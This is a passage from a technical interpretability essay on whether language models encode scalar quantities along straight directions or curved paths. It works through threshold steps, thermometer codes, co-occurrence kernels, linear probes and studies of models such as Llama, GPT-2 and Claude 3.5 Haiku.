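Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied beliefs of this kind in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with one token for every integer from 0 to 999. They gave it long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that had produced the list. The researchers then compared the model's activations for lists with different means and standard deviations.

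In projections onto a few principal components, activations for lists with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. They would lie on a straight line if the model worked like the parabola. Sarfati and colleagues also moved activations in a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 towards the average for 700. When the mean of the model's output reached 500, the output's spread was much larger than 100. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

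The parabola does predict another of their results. They tried to reconstruct the activation for a new combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate displacements for each, and missed the true position. On the parabola, with the mean $m$ measured from a centre of 500, the activation is $(m - 500, 1)/s^2$. Halving the standard deviation $s$ quadruples the displacement for a given change of mean, so the two effects don't add.

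The widening is harder to explain, because a softmax gives an exact prediction for straight-line steering at the final layer. At the midpoint between two final activations $h_0$ and $h_1$, the score of each token is the average of its two scores, so

$$P_{\text{mid}}(k) \propto \sqrt{P_0(k)\,P_1(k)}.$$

Park and colleagues call the straight line between activations primal interpolation and show that it favours tokens that are plausible in both contexts. Halfway between a context likely to be followed by "Paris" and one likely to be followed by "Berlin", both names lose probability to shared continuations such as "the". For two Gaussians with means 300 and 700 and standard deviation 100, the midpoint is a Gaussian with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. This holds for any arrangement of the tokens, so the spread doesn't have to grow under a softmax.

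The normalization before the output doesn't explain the widening either. The midpoint between two points on a sphere lies inside it, and dividing by the norm moves it back out to the surface. This multiplies all the score differences by the same factor greater than 1, which makes the distribution narrower. But normalization can explain some curvature, because a sphere contains no straight segments. The normalized activations have to curve, even if only along dimensions that don't affect the relative probabilities of the numbers.

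More likely, the model's distributions aren't exactly Gaussian. The midpoint at 500 is two standard deviations from each end, so the steered output depends on the tails. If the tails fell off exponentially, like $e^{-|k - 300|/b}$ and $e^{-|k - 700|/b}$, the formula would give equal probability to every number between 300 and 700. Somewhat heavier tails would be reasonable, because an observer who estimates the mean and variance from a finite list should predict the next number with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Heavier tails could also account for part of the curve, because sliding a distribution along the scale gives a straight line of final activations only for special shapes, such as the Gaussian. Comparing the model's log-probabilities far from the mean with a Gaussian's would test this explanation.

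Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the mean, which were 99 per cent accurate by the last layer. The probe vectors rotated gradually as the mean increased, and a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means. The researchers interpret this poor transfer as a sign of curvature and of the limits of any single direction. But a probe using a shared direction would also transfer badly if its cut-off stayed the same, since a cut-off near 325 puts both 600 and 650 on the high side.

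The turning of the probe vectors is also weak evidence. The probe was a softmax over nine means with no intercepts, so the convex-hull argument applies to it too. If each mean is the top prediction in its own contexts, the nine probe vectors can't all lie on a line, even when a single direction in the activations carries all the information about the mean.

Sarfati and colleagues distinguish the geometry of the activations from the geometry of the readouts, and cite the information-geometric view for the idea that the two can differ. In that view, every belief has two sets of coordinates, the activation $h$ and the average unembedding vector $\mathbb{E}[u_S \mid h]$. On a parabola that extends over a long scale, a Gaussian belief with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ has the average vector

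$$\mathbb{E}[u_S \mid h] = \big(m,\, -\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2)\big).$$

As $m$ rises with $s$ fixed, this point follows a parabola while $h$ follows a straight line. Points on the straight line between two average vectors represent mixtures of a distribution with mean 300 and one with mean 700, whereas the straight line between the activations passes through distributions centred on the numbers in between.

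## The case for a curve: threshold steps laid end to end

Suppose we represent each value of S by one vector $x_s$, such as the average activation of contexts with S = s, or the unembedding vector of a number word. Write $\delta_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$ for the step at threshold $t$. Adding the steps below $s$ gives

$$x_s = x_1 + \sum_{t < s} \delta_t.$$

The sum includes a threshold contrast's step $\delta_t$ exactly when $s > t$. This identity holds for any set of vectors, so it requires no assumptions about the model. Laying the steps end to end gives the threshold-step path, whose shape depends only on the lengths of the steps and the angles between them.

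If all the steps point the same way, the path is a straight line. The steps can still differ in length, which puts some neighbouring values closer together than others.

If the steps have only a few distinct directions, the path is a bent line. For the number of times someone went to the doctor last year, the step from zero to one might point in one direction and every later step in another. The path then has a single corner and fits in a plane, however many values the count can take.

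If each step turns slightly from the previous one, the path is a curve. If the steps have equal length and turn by the same angle $\varphi$ in a plane, the values lie on a circle, and two steps that are $n$ apart have a cosine similarity of $\cos n\varphi$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the steps can keep turning into new dimensions, in which case the path never comes back towards its start.

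### Equal steps at right angles

In the extreme case, every step has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. With the steps as coordinate axes, the value $s$ has a 1 in its first $s - 1$ coordinates and a 0 in the rest. This is called a thermometer code because the 1s fill up from the bottom as S rises. For five ratings, the codes form the table of answers to the four threshold questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

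Two values differ in one coordinate for every threshold between them, so

$$\lVert x_s - x_u \rVert^2 = |s - u|.$$

One star and five stars are therefore only 2 apart, although the path between them has length 4. The path also turns by 90 degrees at every scale. If we keep only every tenth value, the longer steps between those values are still at right angles to each other.

Researchers usually picture such a path by plotting its principal components. The first is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the components for a random walk. When the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost exactly at right angles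 to one another, so the walk is close to a thermometer code. The position along each component is a cosine wave. In a long walk, the $k$-th component explains a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, so the first three explain 60.8, 15.2 and 6.8 per cent.

Their proof uses an approximation for long walks, but for exactly equal and orthogonal steps a short exact argument, worked here, gives the same waves. Let the rows of $X$ be the $K$ points after subtracting their average, and let $D$ be the matrix that subtracts each row from the next. In step coordinates, $DX$ is the identity matrix. It follows that $XX^\top$ is the pseudo-inverse of $D^\top D$, meaning that they have the same eigenvectors and their non-zero eigenvalues are reciprocals. The matrix $D^\top D$ has −1 next to the diagonal and 2 on it, except for a 1 at each end. Its eigenvectors are the waves

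$$\cos\frac{\pi k (s - \frac12)}{K}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1,$$

with eigenvalues $4\sin^2(\pi k/2K)$, together with a constant vector whose eigenvalue is zero. The total variance is proportional to $(K^2 - 1)/6$, so the $k$-th component explains

$$\frac{6}{K^2 - 1} \cdot \frac{1}{4 \sin^2(\pi k / 2K)},$$

which tends to $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ as $K$ grows. For five ratings the four shares are 65.5, 18.1, 9.5 and 6.9 per cent.

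As S rises, the first wave goes from one end of its range to the other, while the second goes down and comes back up. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting them against each other gives an exact parabola. The path therefore looks like a smooth arch in this plot, even though it turns through a right angle at every value, each time in a new direction.

The plot shows almost nothing about the individual steps. The squared differences between neighbouring points of the $k$-th wave add up to the same total for every $k$, so each component contains the same share of the squared step length. With 100 values, the first three components contain 83 per cent of the variance but only 3 per cent of the squared step length. In the middle of the path, neighbouring steps look less than 3 degrees apart in that three-dimensional projection, although they are 90 degrees apart in the full space.

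### Horseshoes in other sciences

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) traces the long history of this arch in other fields. Archaeologists encountered it when they tried to put finds in order, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. In a study of ecological conditions across Belgium, position along the arch closely followed altitude.

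Diaconis and colleagues analysed 669 roll calls from the United States House of Representatives in 2005, using the 401 members who voted most regularly. In their model, each legislator has a position on a scale from left to right, each bill has a cut-point on that scale, and legislators on opposite sides of the cut-point vote opposite ways. Each bill is thus a threshold contrast, and a legislator's voting record is a thermometer code, except that yes and no are swapped on some bills, which doesn't affect distances. If the cut-points are spread evenly, the proportion of bills on which two legislators disagree approaches the distance between their positions.

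The real votes gave two horseshoes, one for each party. Diaconis and colleagues replaced each distance $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$ before plotting, because they trusted short distances more than long ones, but they report that ordinary principal components gave a similar picture. A single ordered scale is enough to produce an arch, so an arch doesn't show that S has two independent aspects or that its two extremes have anything in common.

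A high share for the first component is also weak evidence that the steps are parallel. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a random walk has a constant drift, the first component picks out the drift and the rest behave as before. We can apply this to thresholds by giving every step the same shared part of length $a$ and a private part of length $b$ at right angles to everything else. Any two steps then have a cosine similarity of $a^2/(a^2 + b^2)$, and the ratio of the shared variance to the private variance is

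$$\frac{K a^2}{2 b^2}.$$

The steps' shared components add up in a straight line and their private components don't, so the ratio of shared to private variance grows with the number of values. With 100 values and a cosine similarity of 0.1 between steps, the shared direction accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. The first principal component, which also absorbs some of the private variance, accounts for about 94 per cent. Yet any two steps are 84 degrees apart. Bassi and Tomar find that one dimension accounts for over 90 per cent of the variance for a table's column numbers. From this we can infer that the path has an overall direction, but not that its individual steps point in similar directions.

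### Co-occurrence and the geometry of time

None of this explains why a language model's steps should turn. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation that relies only on how often words appear near each other. They prove their results for much simpler models than language models, namely word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn a single vector for each word, whatever its context, from co-occurrence counts alone.

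Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ co-occur, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. Define

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\frac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

This number is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance, and it is close to the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_i P_j)$. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training a model like word2vec approximately factorizes the matrix $M$. If $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner product of the vectors for $i$ and $j$ is $M_{ij}$, so the counts determine the geometry of the vectors.

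Karkada and colleagues' central assumption is that for words on a continuum, $P_{ij}/(P_i P_j)$ depends only on the distance between $i$ and $j$. The ratio should then be the same for "March" and "May" as for "August" and "October". They call this translation symmetry. It implies that $M_{ij} = C(\text{distance})$ for some function $C$, which they call the kernel.

Proposition 1 covers scales that wrap around, such as the calendar. On such a scale, the principal components of the word vectors are sines and cosines of position, and the sine and cosine of each frequency form a pair of equal size. The size of each pair depends on how strongly its frequency is present in the kernel. If the lowest-frequency pair is the largest, the months form a circle in the first two components.

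Proposition 3 covers scales with two ends, such as historical years, for an exponential kernel. Put the scale on the interval from −1 to 1 and let $C(d) = e^{-d/\sigma}$. The components again alternate between sines and cosines, but the frequencies $k_n$ are no longer whole multiples of a basic one. The amplitude of the $n$-th component is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}.$$

Slow waves therefore dominate, and the first two give an open arch. The faster waves add what other researchers had called ripples. When $\sigma$ equals the full length of the scale, the frequencies are the same, apart from the units, as those Diaconis and colleagues derived for voting records in 2008. As $\sigma$ grows, $k_n$ approaches $n\pi/2$ and the shares of variance approach those of the thermometer code.

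To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. For months and for years, $M_{ij}$ depended mainly on the interval, and an exponential kernel fitted well, with two adjustments discussed below. The predicted curves closely matched the word vectors trained on those counts, and also matched activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for prompts such as "In the year 1776". The measured curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, plausibly because Wikipedia covers them so heavily. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place, perhaps because it is also a verb.

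They erased all the information about which months co-occur by setting $P_{ij} = P_i P_j$ for every pair of months, then built new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so months that occur near the same words can get similar vectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

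This kind of robustness makes it hard to treat the thresholds as separately learned concepts. The step from March to April can be learned without sentences that compare the two months, because the whole seasonal vocabulary helps determine it.

### What the kernel implies for thresholds

Karkada and colleagues don't discuss thresholds, but their kernel determines the angle between any two steps. The derivation, worked here, takes a few lines. Let neighbouring values be one unit apart, let $L$ be the length scale of an exponential kernel in those units, and write $r = e^{-1/L}$. The inner product of $x_s$ and $x_u$ is then $r^{|s-u|}$. Each step has squared length

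$$\lVert x_{s+1} - x_s \rVert^2 = 1 - 2r + 1 = 2(1 - r).$$

For two steps that are $n \ge 1$ apart,

$$\delta_s \cdot \delta_{s+n} = r^n - r^{n-1} - r^{n+1} + r^n = -r^{n-1}(1 - r)^2.$$

Dividing by the squared length gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\delta_s, \delta_{s+n}) = -\tfrac12\, r^{n-1}(1 - r).$$

At a length scale of 10 steps, $r$ is 0.905. Neighbouring steps have a cosine similarity of −0.048, or an angle of 92.7 degrees, and steps ten apart have a cosine similarity of −0.019. The steps are nearly orthogonal, and they approach the thermometer code as the length scale increases.

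The small negative cosines still matter because there are many of them. On a long scale, a step's cosines with all the later steps add up to $-\tfrac12$, as do its cosines with all the earlier ones. The squared distance between values $n$ apart is $2(1 - r^n)$, which never exceeds 2. With a length scale of $L = 10$, two values 100 steps apart are 1.41 apart in the embedding space, while exactly orthogonal steps of the same length would put them 4.36 apart. The path resembles a thermometer code only over stretches much shorter than $L$, and over longer ones it winds around a sphere.

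For any kernel that depends only on distance, the cosine similarity of neighbouring steps is $q/2 - 1$, where $q$ is the squared distance across two steps divided by the squared distance across one. One such kernel is the Gaussian, $e^{-d^2/2L^2}$, which has a rounded top at zero instead of the exponential's sharp peak.

| Path | $q$ | Cosine of neighbouring steps | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential kernel, $L = 10$ | 1.905 | −0.048 | 92.7° |
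| Thermometer code | 2 | 0 | 90° |
| Gaussian kernel, $L = 10$ | 3.970 | 0.985 | 9.9° |
| Straight line | 4 | 1 | 0° |

Both kernels describe words that co-occur less as they get further apart, and both produce an arch in the first two components. But the directions for neighbouring thresholds are almost parallel under one kernel and at slightly more than a right angle under the other. This difference depends only on the kernel's values at distances of zero, one and two steps.

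This is where the evidence for an exponential kernel is weakest. For months, Karkada and colleagues found excellent agreement except on the main diagonal, which records how often a month co-occurs with itself. They point out that a constant added to the diagonal leaves the order of the components unchanged, which is correct and protects their predictions about overall shape. It doesn't protect the angles between steps. Adding $\kappa$ to the diagonal at $L = 10$ changes the cosine similarity of neighbouring steps to

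$$-\frac{(1-r)^2 + \kappa}{2(1 - r + \kappa)}.$$

This is −0.18 if $\kappa$ is 0.04 and 0.28 if $\kappa$ is −0.04. When the quantity was years, the kernel fitted the measured values only after a constant was added to them. That shift is harmless here because a constant added to every inner product cancels when we subtract neighbours.

The evidence supports the arch well, but the near-orthogonality of single steps is a prediction that still needs to be measured directly. Real vectors have fewer dimensions than the theory assumes, so they leave out the fastest waves. This barely changes the overall shape, but it straightens the path locally and makes neighbouring steps more alike.

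### Starting from distance instead of thresholds

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, arrive at a curve differently. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Years form an interval, dates within a year form a loop, and a yes-or-no feature, which is either present in a text or absent from it, has only one point.

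The first hypothesis is that a continuous one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value $z$ to a unit vector in the activation space. It then follows from a result in topology that the image has the same basic form as the feature, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a circle becomes a loop. The map need not preserve lengths or angles, so an interval could become an arc, a spiral or a tangle that never crosses itself.

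Their second hypothesis links similarity to distance. For nearby values,

$$\phi(z) \cdot \phi(z') = g\big(d(z, z')^2\big),$$

where $g$ has continuous second derivatives and $g'(0) < 0$. Theorem 1 says that the length of any route along the curve is then $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding distance in the feature. To see why, note that the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\,\phi(z) \cdot \phi(z')$. Since $g(0) = 1$, this is approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$ when $d$ is small. Each short step therefore has a length proportional to the difference in value, and we get the length of the route by adding up the steps.

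The second hypothesis is incompatible with an exactly exponential kernel. In terms of squared distance, that kernel is $g(u) = e^{-\sqrt{u}/L}$, whose slope at zero is infinite. As we divide a fixed stretch of the scale into more steps, the total length of the path grows without limit, so the path has no finite length for the theorem to describe. Under the second hypothesis, doubling a short distance on the scale multiplies the squared distance between the representations by about four, and neighbouring steps become parallel as the scale gets finer. Modell and colleagues therefore describe a smooth curve with a definite tangent at each point, while the exponential kernel gives a path that is rough at every scale. For whole years or whole stars, only the angle between steps at the actual spacing matters, and either account could be approximately right.

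Modell and colleagues studied the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to isolate the part of each activation that concerned the year. The years formed a winding curve in three dimensions, in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99). Recent years lay further apart, so distances along the curve were not proportional to differences in years. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and when they replaced the year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, distance along the curve fitted the new scale with a correlation of 0.99.

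On that logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. We should treat the exact formula with some caution, because it was chosen after the simpler one had failed. But if the steps do lengthen towards the present, translation symmetry in calendar years can't hold exactly for this model, because that symmetry would make all the steps equally long. Neither result bears on whether the thresholds share a direction, since steps of different lengths can still point the same way.

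Modell and colleagues also suggest why a curve might be useful. Each layer of a network begins by applying linear functions to its input. If the network uses only $z$ itself, an arc is enough, because one coordinate of the arc can be proportional to $z$. If it uses polynomials in $z$ up to degree $p$, the curve can extend through $p + 2$ dimensions, with a separate coordinate for each power of $z$.

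The thermometer code takes this argument to its limit. Its coordinate at threshold $t$ is exactly 1 when S is greater than $t$ and 0 otherwise, so we can write any function of S as a constant plus a weighted sum of coordinates:

$$f(s) = f(1) + \sum_{t < s} \big[f(t+1) - f(t)\big].$$

For instance, subtracting the coordinate for "after 1945" from the coordinate for "after 1938" shows whether a year falls between 1939 and 1945. If the years lay on a straight line, no linear function could be high in the middle and low at both ends. The convex-hull argument about output tokens is a special case of this problem.

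This is a reason a network would benefit from a curve, but it is not evidence that training produces one for that purpose. Modell and colleagues call it a working hypothesis. The co-occurrence account has the advantage of not requiring a purpose, since word embedding models form curves even though they have no later layer that uses them.

### A curve can still have a forward direction

A curve can be compatible with a shared direction, because it may still have a forward direction $w$ along which S rises steadily. Such a direction satisfies $w \cdot \delta_t > 0$ at every threshold. Proportional odds requires a forward direction for the average activations, but allows any amount of bending around it.

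On an arc in a plane, a forward direction exists as long as the steps turn by less than 180 degrees in total. In general, it exists unless the steps have a weighted sum of zero with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Steps around a closed loop add up to zero, so the calendar has no forward direction. A thermometer code has one because the sum of its coordinates rises by 1 at each step.

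The exponential kernel also allows a forward direction, but the first principal component may not be one. Diaconis and colleagues write in their summary that the first component can be taken as increasing, but their formula for it, $\sin(3.67(x - \tfrac12))$ with $x$ running from 0 to 1, falls over the first and last 7 per cent of the scale. They observe the same reversal in the votes, where the most extreme legislators sit slightly inside the tips of the horseshoe. With a length scale of a tenth of the range, the first component rises only over the middle 59 per cent.

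The displacement from the lowest value to the highest works better. Its inner product with the step at $t$ is

$$(x_K - x_1) \cdot \delta_t = (1 - r)\big(r^{t-1} + r^{K-1-t}\big),$$

which is always positive. So even a path whose ends curl back in the usual plot can have a direction along which S never falls.

However, the forward direction may be nearly at right angles to every step, which weakens this reply. In a thermometer code with 100 steps, the best forward direction makes an angle of 84 degrees with each step. For an exponential kernel with 100 steps and $L = 10$, the angle is 88 degrees. Suppose the activations for each value scatter equally in all directions around their average. Projecting a 100-step thermometer code onto its forward direction then leaves neighbouring values only a tenth as far apart, relative to the noise, as projecting onto the step between them would. For values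 25 steps apart, the forward direction retains half of the separation. It can therefore distinguish early years from late ones quite well but 1950 from 1951 poorly.

The scatter also determines whether a curved path can go with a shared readout. Suppose the activations for each value follow a Gaussian distribution around $x_s$ with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the adjacent log-odds are

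$$\log \frac{P(S = t+1 \mid h)}{P(S = t \mid h)} = h \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta_t + \text{constant}.$$

The adjacent readouts $\Sigma^{-1}\delta_t$ are parallel if and only if the steps are parallel. The probabilities of the values given an activation form a softmax with $\Sigma^{-1}x_s$ in place of the unembedding vectors, so by the proof for one token per value, the cumulative readouts agree at every activation only if the path is straight. Anyone who accepts the curve but defends a shared readout must therefore hold that the scatter is not Gaussian or that it changes from value to value. This position is coherent, since the zigzag with a shared readout is an example, but whether the scatter is like this can't be determined from the averages alone.

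### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues' theory covers models that give "1950" the same vector in every sentence, but a language model's activation for a word depends on the context. They show this with "May" in Gemma. When the prompt is only that word, its activation stays out of place through every layer. After "The month of the year is", it moves onto the circle over the layers, a movement their theory doesn't explain.

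The co-occurrence account also doesn't cover uncertainty. A word embedding represents the year 1950, whereas an activation may represent a belief that something happened around 1950. The readouts for vague and precise founding years differed because of differences in certainty, which no path of single values can express. The account therefore predicts step directions, but to get the log-odds we would need a separate theory of how activations vary around the path.

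Even for word embeddings, the angles depend partly on a convention. Models such as word2vec learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Training depends only on the inner products between the two kinds, which leaves the angles within each kind undetermined, as with unembedding vectors and activations. Karkada and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming a special starting point for training that keeps the principal components of the two kinds the same. A different starting point could change the angles, but the steps would still span many dimensions.

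In the Wikipedia data, about half of the non-zero eigenvalues of $M$ are negative, which violates the assumption that makes the inner products equal to $M_{ij}$. A weaker version of the assumption gives the same kinds of wave, but with a kernel that is harder to measure. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their predictions are usually wrong about the absolute size of the components but right about the relative sizes and frequencies. The step cosines depend only on relative sizes, but those of the fast components matter as much as those of the slow ones, and the plots compare only the slow components.

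In a language model, a token may also represent only part of a value. Gemma splits a year into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because their last two digits match. These similarities are unrelated to distance in time, and they add to the path a repeating pattern that the kernel leaves out. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, build on the symmetry account and plot curved structures for age and temperature in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They add that calling these shapes manifolds, which strictly means surfaces that look flat up close, is partly convention and partly hope. Whether the path is smooth remains open, and it matters for threshold steps because neighbouring steps become parallel on a smooth curve as the scale gets finer, but never do on a path with an exponential kernel.

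## What trained language models show

A linear probe can perfectly recover a scalar quantity from a language model's activations even when the activations follow a path whose steps all point in different directions. Successful recovery is the usual evidence that a model represents a quantity along one direction, but it is also consistent with a curve.

### What accurate linear decoding shows

To decode a scalar quantity S, a researcher fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is as close as possible to S. The usual measure of success is $R^2$, the share of the variance in S that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

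In the thermometer code, all the steps are perpendicular, so no two thresholds share a step direction. The probe still has an $R^2$ of 1, because $s$ is exactly the sum of the coordinates plus 1.

Any function of S is a constant plus a weighted sum of these coordinates, so a linear probe could recover a random renumbering of the values just as well. Perfect decoding from a representation with this many dimensions therefore doesn't even show that the values are in order.

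Restricting the probe to a few principal components rules out most renumberings, but it still doesn't establish a straight line. On a long thermometer code, the first component is a cosine wave. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 along the scale. The $R^2$ for predicting $x$ from $\cos \pi x$ is their squared correlation:

$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x, \cos \pi x)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)\,\operatorname{Var}(\cos \pi x)} = \frac{(2/\pi^2)^2}{\frac{1}{12} \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

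Half a period of a cosine is nearly straight except at its ends, so one component is almost enough. The second component adds nothing because it is symmetric about the middle of the scale, but the third raises $R^2$ to 0.998.

A straight path can have a lower $R^2$ than the path with 99 perpendicular steps, so a higher $R^2$ does not mean a straighter path. Suppose 100 values lie on a line, with the value $s$ at position $\log s$. Every step points in the same direction, but the best linear prediction of $s$ has an $R^2$ of only 0.80 because the steps shrink as $s$ rises.

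What does a successful probe show, then? If $w \cdot x_s + b = s$ for the average activation $x_s$ of every value, subtracting neighbours gives

$$w \cdot \delta_t = 1 \quad \text{for every threshold } t.$$

So $w$ is a forward direction, and every step advances by the same amount along it. The steps can have any component perpendicular to $w$. On a helix, for example, every step makes the same angle with the axis, so a probe along the axis recovers the position perfectly even though the steps keep changing direction.

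The probe is even weaker evidence about readout directions. If the activations have Gaussian scatter, equal in all directions, around a thermometer code, the adjacent readouts are all perpendicular to each other, as the steps are. The probe for S is still accurate as long as the scatter is small.

### Decoding years from a few components

The best-known evidence for one direction is *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024). As Karkada and colleagues describe it, Gurnee and Tegmark could use a linear probe to decode the year of a historical event, or the latitude and longitude of a place, from relatively few leading principal components of the activations. This is evidence of a forward direction for each quantity. But decoding a number doesn't compare thresholds, so it doesn't show whether "after 1800" and "after 1900" have the same readout.

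Karkada and colleagues derive the same result from a curve. Their Proposition 4 assumes evenly spaced values on a scale that wraps around, the translation symmetry described earlier, and larger amplitudes for slower waves. The best linear probe on the leading components then approximates the function $f(x) = x$ with a sum of the slowest waves, and its error is the part of that function made up of faster waves.

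For a long scale in one dimension, if the probe has the $R$ slowest frequencies, their proof gives a relative squared error (which is $1 - R^2$ in the usual notation) of

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \sum_{n > R} \frac{1}{n^2} \le \frac{6}{\pi^2 R}.$$

Each frequency uses two components, a sine and a cosine, so the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components. With six components, the probe leaves about 17 per cent of the variance unexplained.

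A scale with two ends is much easier to decode than a loop. The components worked out earlier show this when we compare the loop with a long thermometer code.

| Components | Variance missed on a loop | Variance missed on a thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 17.3% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 0.02% |

On a loop, the coordinate has to jump somewhere from its highest value to its lowest, for instance between December and January, and smooth waves approximate a jump poorly. Without the jump, the error falls as the inverse cube of the number of components.

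Karkada and colleagues tested the proposition on years, which don't wrap around. They took word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 and fitted a linear probe to 60 of them at a time, repeating this 100 times for each number of components. They report that the training error fell at the predicted rate. However, the exponential kernel they use for years also implies a cubic rate when the scale has two ends, because the relevant waves are sines whose overlap with $f(x) = x$ shrinks as the inverse square of their frequency, so their squared overlaps shrink as the inverse fourth power. If the measured error fell more slowly than the cubic rate, real word vectors must be less regular than the theory assumes. The upper bound could still hold, but agreement with it would be a weak test.

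When the number of components reached 60, the probe fitted the 60 training years almost perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. A probe with as many free weights as training examples can fit any numbers assigned to those examples, as with the thermometer code.

The proposition supports the curve position because it shows that linear decoding can be accurate even when the path winds through many dimensions. Accurate linear decoding is therefore weaker evidence for a single direction, though the proposition does not show that any particular language model lacks one. Neither the proof nor the experiment involves threshold contrasts.

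### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) is the most detailed study of a scalar quantity inside a large model. The study, done at Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in texts with limited line width, such as old emails and source code. To predict where a line ends, the model must keep track of how many characters the line already contains, although its input consists of tokens with no lengths attached.

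The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku inferred the width of a text from its first lines and predicted breaks reliably by the third line. The quantity S is the number of characters since the last line break.

A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. By coincidence, the first component of a thermometer code would give almost exactly the same value. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the probe's accuracy doesn't mean the model represents the count along a single line.

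They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. They also found ten learned features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges further along the line. They compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

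The need for six components shows that no single direction holds most of the structure. The components are less informative about the angle between neighbouring steps. With 150 values, a thermometer code would have 91 per cent of its variance in six components, and its path would also look smooth in them. The 5 per cent of Haiku's variance outside the six components could therefore contain much of the individual steps. The path turns over tens of characters, but we can't say how much it turns from one character to the next.

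The researchers also trained 150 logistic probes, each for a single count rather than a threshold. The probe for 42 scores high when the count is 42 and low when it is 10 or 90, whereas a probe for "more than 42" should score high at 90. Together, the probes form a softmax classifier with a typical error of 5 characters. Six components account for 82 per cent of the variance among the 150 weight vectors.

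This is not direct evidence that the readout directions differ, because the formula that Gurnee and colleagues give for the classifier has no intercepts. By the convex-hull argument, the weight vectors of such a classifier would have to spread out even if the model stored the count along one direction. The difference between the weight vectors for 42 and 43 gives the adjacent readout at that threshold, but Gurnee and colleagues compare the weight vectors themselves.

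To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers changed the count that it perceives. They took a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters out of a permitted 50, where the next word was "aluminum" and didn't fit. They then subtracted the average activation for the actual count and added the average for another:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Doing this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. Changing only the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace was enough. In a separate test, deleting the leading components greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break.

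These experiments support the view that the subspace matters to the model's behaviour, but showing that six dimensions are enough doesn't show that one would be too few. Gurnee and colleagues give two arguments that it would be. The first concerns resolution. If 150 counts lie on a ray, far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the highest counts need very long vectors. Normalization makes this worse, because projecting a ray's points onto a sphere brings distant ones close together in angle. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all its points stay at a similar distance from the origin.

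The second argument concerns comparison. The model detects that a line is nearly full by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines. It does this with an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text. The head scores each earlier position by an inner product between two vectors. If the count and the width were each stored along a single direction, this score would be their product, which grows with both. With curves, the head can rotate one curve onto the other so that the score is highest when the count is slightly below the width. The cosine similarity between the probes for counts and widths is at most about 0.25 in the original space, but after the head's rotation it is close to 1 for the matching pairs.

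These are good reasons for the path to bend at this stage of the computation, but they don't imply that every threshold needs its own readout. A later stage seems not to need a separate readout for each threshold.

### One plane for many thresholds

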